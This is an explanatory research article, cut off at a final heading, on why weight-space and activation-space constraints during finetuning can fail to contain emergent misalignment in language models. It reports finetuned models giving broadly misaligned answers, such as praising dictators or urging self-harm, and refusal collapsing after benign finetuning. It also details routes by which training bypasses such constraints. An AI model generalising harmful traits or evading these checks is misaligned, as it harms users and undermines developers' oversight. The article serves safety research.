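# Geometric and weight-space constraints on finetuning, and why they can fail to contain trait generalisation

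## What finetuning changes and where a constraint can be placed

Finetuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A hospital, for instance, might finetune a general model on medical questions. Finetuning sometimes also changes the model's behaviour on subjects that the examples don't cover. A model that learns to give reckless medical advice may begin to give reckless advice about money or home repairs as well. Geometric and weight-space constraints are one family of proposed remedies. They limit the shape, size or location of the change that finetuning makes inside the model, in the hope that the model will learn the narrow task and otherwise behave as before.

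Most of the terms needed to test that hope come from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies personas, which are consistent patterns of behaviour that a word such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" can describe. A more neutral word is trait. The in-domain rate is the share of sampled answers that show the trait on the kind of prompt in the finetuning data, and the out-of-domain rate is the same share for other kinds of prompt. The trait has generalised when finetuning raises the out-of-domain rate. Containment means that the model learns the narrow task fully without showing the trait elsewhere. A constraint that lowers both rates by making the model learn less does not achieve containment.

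### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies them by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a table of numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text the model receives. Activations are the vectors that the model computes while processing a particular text, so they differ from input to input.

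Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The usual reference for this description is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers in two language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, meaning a few directions and their combinations, and that later layers read them out. This makes it plausible that one direction in the stream could carry something as abstract as recklessness. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, and several other researchers use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

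Training proceeds by gradient steps. The model predicts the next token of an example, and the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the correct token little probability. The gradient G lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. In its simplest form, a gradient step moves all the weights a small distance the other way, replacing W with W − ηG, where η is the learning rate. Many such steps add up to a total change ΔW, the finetuning update:

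W = W₀ + ΔW

Here W₀ is the matrix before finetuning. After finetuning, the layer computes W₀x + ΔWx for any input x. The size and effect of the extra term depend on x, but it is not restricted to inputs that resemble the finetuning data.

### Updates of low rank

Many finetuning experiments already restrict ΔW, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to save memory and storage. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves W₀ untouched and writes the update as a product of two thin matrices:

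ΔW = BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The update's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which ΔW can change the layer's output, is therefore at most r. B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. A constant α/r scales the update. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank. In GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

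Unrestricted finetuning of a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix trains 26,214,400 numbers. LoRA at rank 1 trains 5,120 in B and 5,120 in A, a total of 10,240, which is 2,560 times fewer. Each additional rank adds another 10,240, so rank 32, a common setting in the experiments on trait generalisation, trains 327,680, or 1.25% of the number in the full matrix. A factorised update with no restriction on its rank would need r = 5,120 and 52,428,800 numbers, twice as many as the matrix itself.

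In a rank-1 update, A is a single row, so Ax is a single number, and the update adds that number times the fixed vector B to the layer's output. The update can therefore move the output only along one line, whatever the input. Even with this severe restriction, rank-1 updates can still produce broadly misaligned models.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of trait generalisation comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code, though the prompts did not ask for security holes. According to Nadaf, the training set had 6,000 examples, and the finetuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or advocated human eradication. Betley and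 colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

Their most informative control kept nearly the same code but had the user request vulnerable code as material for a security course. Broad misalignment then largely disappeared. Training on secure code did not produce it either, according to the account of the experiment in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the result. The runs differed in the intent that the examples implied.

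Most later studies score the effect as Betley and colleagues did. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In the judge prompt that *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces, an alignment score of 0 means a harmful, dangerous or unethical answer. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50 (above 50 in some papers), which excludes gibberish.

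Rates from different papers are not comparable, even when the papers share these thresholds, because rates also depend on the questions and the judge. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on a set of 48 preregistered questions. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues (2026) in which identical answers gave substantially different rates under other judges or thresholds. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment marks, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular mark. A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour it counts. When Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, models with near-identical overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways. The reliable comparison is between a finetuned model and its own control, on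 the same questions and with the same judge.

### Disputes over replication

The original experiment does not carry over easily to open models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried it on 12 open models from four families, with two random seeds each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect on both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. In the models that became misaligned, the change came late in training, after they had learned on average 93% of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein had a judge mark completions of 240 unfinished sentences, instead of using the usual scoring rule, and looked for a statistically significant gap between the insecure-code model and a twin trained on secure code. A model that shows no significant gap might still give some misaligned answers under the usual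 rule.

Nadaf's results for smaller models are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The educational version is the control that defines the phenomenon, but at this scale it did not give fewer misaligned answers than the insecure code, and if anything it gave more.

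Bad advice is a stronger trigger than insecure code in this model. Turner and colleagues (2025) published datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports recommendations, and much of the research on constraints uses them. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with the financial data, but they doubt its robustness. They trained the model on bad advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not restore it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They also found that abrupt turns in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had treated as a signature of the effect, did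 not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

These results weaken claims about how common the effect is and how quickly it reverses, but they do not show that it is an artefact of finetuning in general. Domingues and colleagues paired 12 of their 13 harmful datasets with benign ones that had the same prompts but good answers. The benign versions produced almost no misalignment across eight open models. The bad-advice datasets are therefore a usable starting point for testing constraints, provided each experiment first shows a clear effect without the constraint.

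### Extracting a trait direction

Many constraints need a target, and the usual one is a trait direction in the residual stream. The standard recipe is a difference of means. Researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that do not, run the model over both sets, and record the residual-stream vector h at a given layer. The direction is

v = (mean of h over answers with the trait) − (mean of h over answers without it)

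For example, Mukherjee and colleagues compare unsafe and safe answers to the same medical prompts. Using the same prompts removes differences of topic, but v still includes any other average difference between the two sets of answers, such as length or tone.

Nadaf's method runs the same answer through the model twice, once after an instruction presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction presenting the speaker as careful. The difference in activations then reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf combined many such differences into a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas, and the four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a comparable core built from contrasts of style, so tone explains only a small part of it.

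Direction-based constraints began to look promising after an experiment by Soligo and colleagues (2025), described in an Alignment Forum post. They finetuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, which made 18.8% of its answers misaligned, and extracted a difference-of-means direction at each of the 48 layers. Adding one of these directions to the residual stream of the original, aligned model made as many as 50% of its answers misaligned, with the strongest effect in the middle layers.

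They also ran the test in reverse, by projecting the direction out. With v̂ as the direction scaled to length 1, the operation replaces h with

h − (v̂·h)v̂

so that the stream has no component left along v̂. In a second medical model with nine small adapters, projecting out each layer's own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 11.25% to 0%. A single direction from that model, removed from a different one that had learned from extreme-sports advice with 336 adapters, cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%. Separate finetuning runs on different subjects had evidently arrived at something similar. Nadaf later measured the shifts in three published bad-advice models and put their agreement at 0.90 on a scale where matched random adapters score 0.11.

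Even if one direction carries the trait in all these models, a finding by Soligo and colleagues complicates blocking it during finetuning. A single rank-1 adapter can also induce misalignment by adding its vector B to the residual stream, and B had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer, where 1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular. Removing the direction from B lowered misalignment by 30%, while removing it from the residual stream at that layer lowered misalignment by 76%. An adapter can therefore write a vector nearly perpendicular to the direction found in the activations and still produce the same behaviour.

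The size of the effect also varies with the method. Nadaf's subspace, which came from the model before any harmful finetuning, accounted for only 36% of the misalignment when it was projected out of the finetuned model. Projecting out a direction after finetuning also doesn't show what training would have done if that direction had been blocked from the start.

### Four places for a constraint

A constraint can act on the weight update, ΔW. For a matrix that writes into the residual stream, replacing the gradient G with G − v̂v̂ᵀG removes the part of each step that would push the output along v̂. Capping the rank of ΔW, penalising its size, or training only some layers also constrains the update. Anyone who has the weights from before and after finetuning can check such a constraint by inspecting ΔW.

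An activation-space constraint restricts h during finetuning. The developer either projects the trait direction out of the stream on each training example or adds a loss penalty that grows with the component v̂·h. The weights can change in any way that respects the restriction. The developer checks the constraint by measuring v̂·h on a sample of text.

A gate controls when the update acts. The layer computes W₀x + sΔWx, where s depends on the prompt and should be close to 1 inside the intended domain and close to 0 outside it. Without an explicit gate, finetuning seems to learn only a rough version of this filter. In the model with nine adapters, Soligo and colleagues found two that specialised in medical misalignment and six that appeared to produce misalignment in general.

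An output-level constraint applies directly to the model's behaviour on prompts the developer chooses, without referring to any internal quantity. The developer picks prompts outside the finetuning domain and penalises the finetuned model when its answer probabilities on them differ from the original model's. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

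At all four places, whether a constraint holds is a separate question from whether the trait stays contained. Inspecting weights, activations, gate values or probabilities shows whether the constraint holds. Testing containment requires sampled answers from inside and outside the domain, and a matched random control, which applies the same constraint to a random direction or subspace of equal size. Nadaf tried the projection in two of the four places, and neither confined the trait to the trained domain. Applied to the weight gradient, the projection left broad misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without it. Applied to the activations, it reduced broad misalignment to 0.0% but also eliminated the narrow trained behaviour.

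## Why a constraint can hold exactly while the trait still appears

Nadaf's gradient projection left broad misalignment almost unchanged, which could have happened even if the projection worked correctly. Dozens of layers and often hundreds of training steps separate the constrained weights from the answers that show the trait, so a guarantee about the weights implies less about the answers than the word "orthogonal" suggests.

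### What an orthogonal update guarantees

Write all the model's weights as one long list θ, and let T(θ) be a smooth score for the trait, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of reckless answers. If ∇T is the gradient of this score, Taylor's theorem gives, for an update Δθ that starts from θ₀,

T(θ₀ + Δθ) = T(θ₀) + ∇T(θ₀)·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ + …

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of T, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If Δθ is orthogonal to ∇T(θ₀), the term ∇T(θ₀)·Δθ is zero, so T is unchanged to first order. The constraint does not limit the term with H, which grows with the square of the update's size.

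The rule comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) applied it to every output of the network on every example of the old task, so with n examples and c outputs, the update must be orthogonal to n × c gradients. Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the method is robust to forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the outputs depend linearly on the weights. Gradients never change in that regime, so a first-order guarantee covers updates of any size, but real networks depart from this idealisation.

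Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to language models in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They removed the part of each safety-training gradient that would change the loss on a few reference datasets of general ability. They caution that the guarantee is local and covers only the reference losses they chose.

An example with two weights, a and b, shows how much the neglected term can matter. Let T = a + b²/2, and start at (0, 0). The gradient of T is (1, b), which is (1, 0) at the start, so an orthogonal update can change b but not a. Moving to (0, 2) satisfies the constraint exactly but raises T from 0 to 2.

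The obvious fix is to re-estimate the gradient as the weights move. At any point (a, b) the allowed direction is (−b, 1), so a must fall as b rises. With very small steps, the weights follow the curve a = −b²/2 and arrive at (−2, 2), where T is still 0. With n equal steps in b, T rises by 2/n, which is 2 for one step, 0.2 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

Sun and colleagues compared fixed and re-estimated gradients while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model scored 3.33% before training and 1.57% after training without projection. Projecting with gradients from the start of training did not prevent the drop, and the model scored 1.50%. It scored 2.91% when the gradients were re-estimated every ten steps and 3.35% when they were re-estimated every five. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, however, the fixed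 gradients gave the best result, 74.93%, compared with 72.79% for re-estimation every five steps.

Re-estimation also protects only the score whose gradient the developer computes. Suppose that S = b²/2 measures the same trait on another set of prompts. Along the curve that holds T at 0, S rises from 0 to 2. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they varied the reference data. Gradients from truthfulness data restored the SimpleQA score to 3.17% but barely changed the helpfulness score, which was 87.54%, compared with 87.52% without projection. Gradients from helpfulness data raised the helpfulness score to 88.74%, but SimpleQA recovered only to 1.94%. A trait such as recklessness can appear in more domains than a developer is likely to include in T.

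The gradient of the score S is (0, 0) at the start, so a projection has nothing to remove. An aligned model may be close to this situation for any score that cannot fall below zero, because a smooth score has zero gradient at its minimum. Blocking the gradient of each output separately is a stronger constraint. According to *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024), it in effect confines the update to directions in which the old tasks' losses have no curvature.

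Nadaf measured the first-order overlap between harmful updates and the gradient of a trait score. The score was the log-probability of misaligned continuations minus that of aligned ones, on prompts unrelated to the training data, and Nadaf computed its gradient in the original model. The complete updates of three published bad-advice models overlapped with this gradient five to seven times less than the first training step on insecure code did, and also less than a first step on harmless chat. By this first-order measure, updates that had made models broadly misaligned looked safer than a step of benign training.

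First-order measurements still have some predictive value. In Nadaf's finetuning runs, the overlap at the first step correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the score later moved on each group of prompts. But most of this correlation reflected how easily the score on those prompts moves under any training.

### Routes through the layers

The layered structure of a transformer provides further ways around a constraint, which would exist even if every score were linear in the weights.

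One way the trait can still appear is through frozen layers. Suppose a constraint stops an early layer's update from writing along the trait direction v̂, so that v̂ᵀΔW = 0. The update instead writes 2 units along another direction û. A later layer, whose weights never change, already converts û into v̂ with weight 0.8, so after that layer the residual stream has an extra trait component of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Inspecting the weights would reveal no violation, because the early update has no component along v̂ and the later layer has no update.

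Applying the constraint to every layer does not close this route. If earlier updates change a layer's input from x to x + Δx, the layer's output changes by

W₀Δx + ΔW(x + Δx)

The constraint removes v̂ only from the ΔW term, so the original weights W₀ can still write along v̂ in response to the changed input. This could explain how the rank-1 adapter of Soligo and colleagues induced misalignment by adding a vector almost perpendicular to the trait direction. To block this route, a developer would have to forbid û and every other direction that later layers convert into v̂. In a linear network, the developer could find those directions by multiplying v̂ backwards through the later matrices, but in a transformer the conversion also depends on the text.

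Finetuning can also change how strongly later layers respond to an existing trait component. The condition v̂ᵀΔW = 0 restricts what the change to a matrix can write, but not what it can read. If ordinary text already produces a component of 0.5 along v̂, and a later layer responds with 1 unit of output per unit of input, the contribution is 0.5. Raising the response to 4 raises the contribution to 2, but a developer who measured v̂·h at that layer's input would see no change.

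*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) reports a change of this general kind in how models refuse harmful requests. Finetuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that aligned models answered from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The researchers then decoded the residual stream after each layer as if it were the last. A refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but a compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. When they transplanted activations between the models from before and after finetuning, the final layer had the largest effect on whether the model refused or complied. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening could halve the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights, which also suggests that much of the refusal mechanism had survived. These results show that finetuning can change behaviour in the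 late layers while an internal signal persists. Because the experiments imposed no projection, they do not show that training takes this route when a constraint blocks another.

The last possibility is that a different direction takes over the function of the blocked one. Projecting 4 directions out of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream leaves 5,116 dimensions and removes, on average, 4/5,120 (0.08%) of a random vector's squared length, so finetuning can still use almost all of the space. A substitute direction works if later layers already respond to it as they did to the blocked one, or if they learn to.

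Counting dimensions exaggerates this freedom, because directions differ in how much they affect the model. Nadaf built an eight-dimensional subspace of the weights from the updates of the bad-advice models and found that the loss curved about 6.9 times as strongly there as in a random subspace of the same size. A substitute outside that subspace might therefore need a larger update to have the same effect. Whether training would make that larger update depends on how much the trait lowers the loss on the finetuning data, and has to be tested by experiment.

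### Projected gradients and the Adam optimiser

So far the constraint has held exactly, but the usual way of imposing it, which is to project each gradient before the optimiser uses it, may not achieve that. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the common choice for language models is Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by −ηm/√s, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, so each weight's change is scaled separately. On the first step, the change is −η times the sign of the gradient.

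This rescaling can turn an allowed gradient into a forbidden step. Suppose the forbidden direction is (1, 2) and projection has left the gradient (2, −1), which is orthogonal to it because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Adam's first step is η(−1, 1), whose product with (1, 2) is η rather than zero. The step's component along the forbidden direction is about 32% of its length. This problem disappears if the forbidden direction coincides with a single coordinate, because a gradient entry that is always zero produces no step, but trait directions usually mix thousands of coordinates.

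*LDAdam* (2024) gives the general reason, which is that Adam's steps depend on the choice of coordinate system. To compress language models to a fixed size, Helcig and Alistarh (2026), in *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds*, projected the gradient onto the plane of changes that keep the size constant. They note that Adam's scaling rotates the step off that plane, so their method moves back onto the constraint after every step. It also projects Adam's running average m, which could otherwise carry forbidden components over from earlier steps. *ResQAdam* (2026) reports the same problem for steps that use only the sign of each entry.

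The simplest fix is to project the step after the optimiser has computed it, as in *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024). *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning* (2026) projects the weight displacement instead of the gradient, which has the same advantage. *Subspace Networks* (2025) modifies AdamW so that all entries in a matrix row share one scale, which keeps the rows inside their permitted subspace. For the constraint v̂ᵀΔW = 0, the entries in each column would have to share a scale instead.

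Even a small leak can cause harm. A theorem in *PLATE* (2026) shows that when the permitted updates are only approximately orthogonal to what the old inputs use, at least one of them causes a definite amount of forgetting. This is the worst case, and a given finetuning run may never move in that direction. Still, any report that gradient projection failed should include v̂ᵀΔW for the finished update. If it isn't zero, the failure may have come from the optimiser rather than a route through the layers.

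### The curvature theorem

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training can bend towards sensitive directions even when it starts perpendicular to them. They study the loss of a desirable skill, such as refusing harmful requests, but the same geometry applies to the appearance of a trait.

Their measure of sensitivity is the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly small changes in the weights alter the model's answer probabilities. If the model starts at its best on the skill, a small update Δθ costs about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace, and P is the projection onto it. With g as the gradient of the finetuning loss, the theorem has three conditions, all of which concern the starting point:

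1. A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity. The d largest eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Finetuning starts almost perpendicular to those directions, so the length of Pg is at most ε.
3. The gradient turns towards them as the weights move. In symbols, ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the Hessian of the finetuning loss and γ measures how strongly the path bends.

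A finetuning loss with two weights illustrates the bending. Let L = −b − sb, where only s is sensitive, and start both weights at zero. The slope of L along s is −b, which is zero at first, so training moves only b. Once b is positive, increasing s also lowers the loss, so training starts to increase s. After a short time t, b is about t and s is about t²/2.

The theorem generalises this. For training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights θ(t) satisfy

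‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ₀)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − cεt − O(t³)

where c depends on the largest eigenvalue of F. In plain words, movement into the sensitive subspace grows at least as fast as the square of training time, so that twice the training gives about four times the drift. This holds in a limited window. Early on, the term with ε can cancel the bound, and later the cubic terms can.

Springer and colleagues then derive a quartic law, in which the damage to the skill grows with t⁴. The damage is roughly half the square of the drift, which gives t⁴, but their approximation of the damage has an error of order t³, which can exceed the t⁴ term when t is small. The proof therefore needs a tighter error estimate to establish the quartic law, though the drift bound is unaffected.

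The theorem also covers less than the paper's rhetoric about failing defences suggests, because it describes training without a projection. If the developer removes the sensitive component from every actual step, using a fixed subspace, then P(θ(t) − θ₀) is zero throughout, and s never moves in the example. The theorem undermines reliance on the starting gradient alone, as when a developer judges a dataset safe because its first gradients are perpendicular to a sensitive direction. Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that follow the sensitive subspace as it changes. A fixed projection remains vulnerable to those changes and to the routes through the layers.

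Guo and colleagues finetuned on harmless examples chosen because their gradients conflicted little with safety, but refusal still collapsed about as badly as it did with random examples. Sensitivity also shifted during finetuning. In one matrix of the final layer, the largest Fisher eigenvalue for refusal rose 11.2-fold after 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Sensitive directions identified before finetuning can therefore go out of date quickly.

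The experiments by Springer and colleagues test only part of the theory. They estimated F in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. The procedure somewhat favours this result, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. Guo and colleagues offer better support for the first condition, because they applied the same method to a comparison task. The largest eigenvalues held 49% of the measured total for refusal and 27% for science questions. But Guo and colleagues also found that safety training had made the largest eigenvalues for refusal about a hundred times smaller in most layers, which fits poorly with an account in which alignment occupies a sharply curved region.

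In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues finetuned both models on seven datasets, and a judge model scored the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Before finetuning, Qwen scored 1.24 and Llama 1.11. Full finetuning on bad medical advice raised the scores to 3.86 and 3.65. The researchers also calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, for each finished update. In full finetuning, this score was generally higher for the harmful and bad-advice datasets than for the benign ones, but it predicted harmfulness less reliably. Finetuning on 100 school mathematics problems, a benign dataset with low overlap, raised Qwen's harmfulness score to 3.42. With LoRA, which most experiments on trait generalisation use, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

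Nobody has yet shown that the third condition holds in a language model. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, because the calculation required too much compute, and they did not track the drift during training. They computed their overlap score from the finished update, so it does not show whether the path curved into the sensitive subspace or headed there from the first step. Finetuning on bad medical advice could well head there from the first step, in which case the second condition fails. Two further idealisations are less troubling. The main proof assumes a starting model that is perfect at the skill, but an appendix replaces this with a milder local condition. Gradient flow also leaves out Adam and the noise of small batches, which may change the rate of drift without removing its cause.

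### Orthogonal weights and unchanged outputs

Developers who merge finetuned models face the same gap between weights and behaviour. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to add the finetuning update of an instruction-following model to a reasoning model, which uses special markers to separate its reasoning from its final answer. In Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, the main directions of the two models' updates were nearly orthogonal, with average cosines below 0.1 almost everywhere. Even full orthogonality would not guarantee that the merged model keeps the reasoning model's format, because the instruction update can still change a layer's output. If, for some input, the reasoning update adds (1, 0) to that output and the instruction update adds (0, 1), the merged layer adds (1, 1) where the reasoning model added (1, 0).

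Huang and colleagues turned this observation into a proposition. They take the S main output directions and the S main input directions of the instruction update in each of K weight matrices. The weight changes that can be built from these directions form a space of KS² dimensions, or 256 per matrix with their choice of S = 16. A matrix J, of rank r, converts a small weight change into a change in the model's output scores at the markers. If r is larger than KS², and the spaces have no special alignment, then every non-zero change in the space alters the scores to first order. If r is smaller, some changes may leave the scores unchanged, but the probability that all of them do is zero. The argument does not depend on orthogonality to the reasoning update. The proposition does not give the size of the change in scores, which could be negligible for a particular update.

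A condition on inputs, called a null-space constraint, gives firmer protection. The developer runs the model on reference text, records the input h that each weight matrix receives, and requires ΔWh = 0 for every recorded h. Each matrix's output then stays exactly the same on the recorded inputs and all their linear combinations. If the recording covers every token of a reference prompt and every weight matrix, the model's answer probabilities for that prompt also stay the same. The first layer produces its old output, so the second layer receives its recorded input, and so on through the last layer.

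Huang and colleagues recorded inputs only at the markers in 150 reasoning examples, which left the update more freedom. They derive a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the markers that shrinks with the fourth power of the update's size, assuming that the recorded inputs account for all first-order changes there. This assumption is doubtful because, through attention, the output at a marker also depends on earlier tokens, which the constraint does not restrict. Their algorithm also adds a stabilising term to the projection formula, so it shrinks ΔWh without making it exactly zero. In practice, the merged models followed instructions better and largely kept their reasoning performance.

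An exact constraint of this kind would keep the model's answers to the reference prompts unchanged, whichever internal direction the trait might use. It does not guarantee this for a prompt whose activations fall outside the span of the recorded ones. Wider coverage also limits what the model can learn. If the recorded inputs span 5,000 of a matrix's 5,120 input dimensions, the update can respond to only 120, and if they span all 5,120, ΔW must be zero. The narrow task must therefore produce activations at least partly outside the span of the recorded inputs, or the constraint will prevent the model from learning the task as well.

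## Removing or penalising a trait direction in activations

An update that writes nothing along the trait direction can still cause a later, frozen layer to write along it. Constraints on activations avoid this problem by acting on the residual stream during training, regardless of which layer produced the trait component. However, they act only on the text that the model processes during finetuning, and developers usually switch them off afterwards, so suppressing the trait then depends on the trained weights alone.

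### Four operations on a trait direction

As before, h is the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer, and v̂ is the trait direction v scaled to length 1. The trait component of h is v̂·h. Researchers have tried four ways of interfering with this component during finetuning.

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Projecting the direction out | h → h − (v̂·h)v̂ |
| Penalising movement along it | loss → loss + λ·max(0, v̂·h − v̂·h₀)² |
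| Adding it (preventative steering) | h → h + εv |
| Subtracting it (steering away) | h → h − εv |

In the penalty, h₀ is the original model's vector for the same token, and λ sets its strength. The trait component can still rise above its original value, but any such rise adds to the loss. In the two steering operations, ε is a fixed positive number that the developer chooses.

Projecting out a trait direction sets every token's component along it to zero, while subtraction shifts every component by the same amount. If two tokens have trait components of 3 and 0.5, projection leaves both at 0, and subtracting 2 leaves them at 1 and −1.5.

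Steering and projection also differ in the gradient they pass back to earlier layers. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered vector. Steering adds or subtracts a constant, which does not affect the derivative, so the earlier layers receive g in full, including any pressure to raise or lower the trait component. Projection removes the part of g along the trait direction v̂, so they receive g − (v̂·g)v̂, which contains no such pressure. Training can therefore adjust the earlier layers to counteract steering but not projection.

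### Projection during finetuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation finetuning, which uses projection during training as a remedy for unwanted generalisation. They found candidate directions with two standard tools, principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts. Casademunt and colleagues projected the chosen directions out during finetuning, then tested the model with the projection switched off.

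*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that projecting out the trait direction during finetuning, then switching the projection off for testing, cut the misalignment caused by insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Switching the projection off makes the test much harder to pass, because a model tested with it still on might have learned the trait but be unable to show it.

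Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version, which they call persona-orthogonal finetuning. They used a single direction, the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers, rather than searching through many candidates. They projected this direction out of a band of late layers while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, then removed the projection and sampled 800 answers to the eight questions of Betley and colleagues. Of these answers, 1.6% (about 13) were both coherent and misaligned, compared with 4.4% (about 35) when they had projected out a random direction and 4.75% (about 38) when they had projected out nothing.

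The random control makes it likely that the choice of direction mattered, although with only one training run per condition, the difference could be due to chance. The effect on the narrow task is harder to judge. After persona-orthogonal finetuning, 8.0% of the model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random control, and Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the model kept the narrow skill. But without any projection, the figure was 27.8%. If the three figures are comparable, projecting out even a random direction removed well over half of the narrow behaviour. Weaker learning cannot by itself explain the drop in misalignment, because the random control lost nearly as much of the narrow behaviour and stayed misaligned. Still, containment requires the model to learn the narrow task at full strength, which it did not do in this experiment.

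Nadaf's projection had a larger effect but also a larger drawback. Nadaf finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice while projecting the persona subspace, extracted beforehand from the original model, out of the residual stream. Over three seeds, this reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. It also reduced the number of test prompt groups with misaligned answers from 58 of 83 to none. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left broad misalignment at 27.5%.

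That control matches the size of the subspace and the layers, but not how much of the residual stream's activity the subspace carries. Removing a subspace that carries more activity could disturb the model in ways that removing a less active one does not. For example, the projection might have worked by disrupting the model's role as a helpful assistant, because the persona subspace overlaps with a direction linked to that role (average cosine 0.565). When Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the experiment, misalignment was again 0.0%. The average coherence score also rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

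But the model no longer gave the bad advice it had been trained to give. Narrow adherence, which measures how consistently the model gives that advice, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf had decided beforehand to count a loss of more than five percentage points as a failure. The drop is not quite independent evidence, because the adherence score and the misalignment rate come from the same alignment ratings, and any intervention that made all the answers better aligned would lower both. A model that Nadaf trained on harmless data under the same projection kept full adherence, but this result relies on the same ratings, so it cannot show whether the projection preserves learning in general.

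The narrow behaviour may have disappeared because giving reckless advice about one subject is itself an instance of recklessness. If the persona subspace represents recklessness in every domain, a projection that removes it on every input will remove the trained behaviour along with its generalisation. Insecure code may depend less on the persona, because a model can write a faulty database query without adopting one. If so, projection should contain a trait best when the narrow task does not need that trait. The experiments so far do not test this directly, because Drake and Eberstadt and Nadaf used different models, directions and layers as well as different tasks.

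### Penalising a set of features

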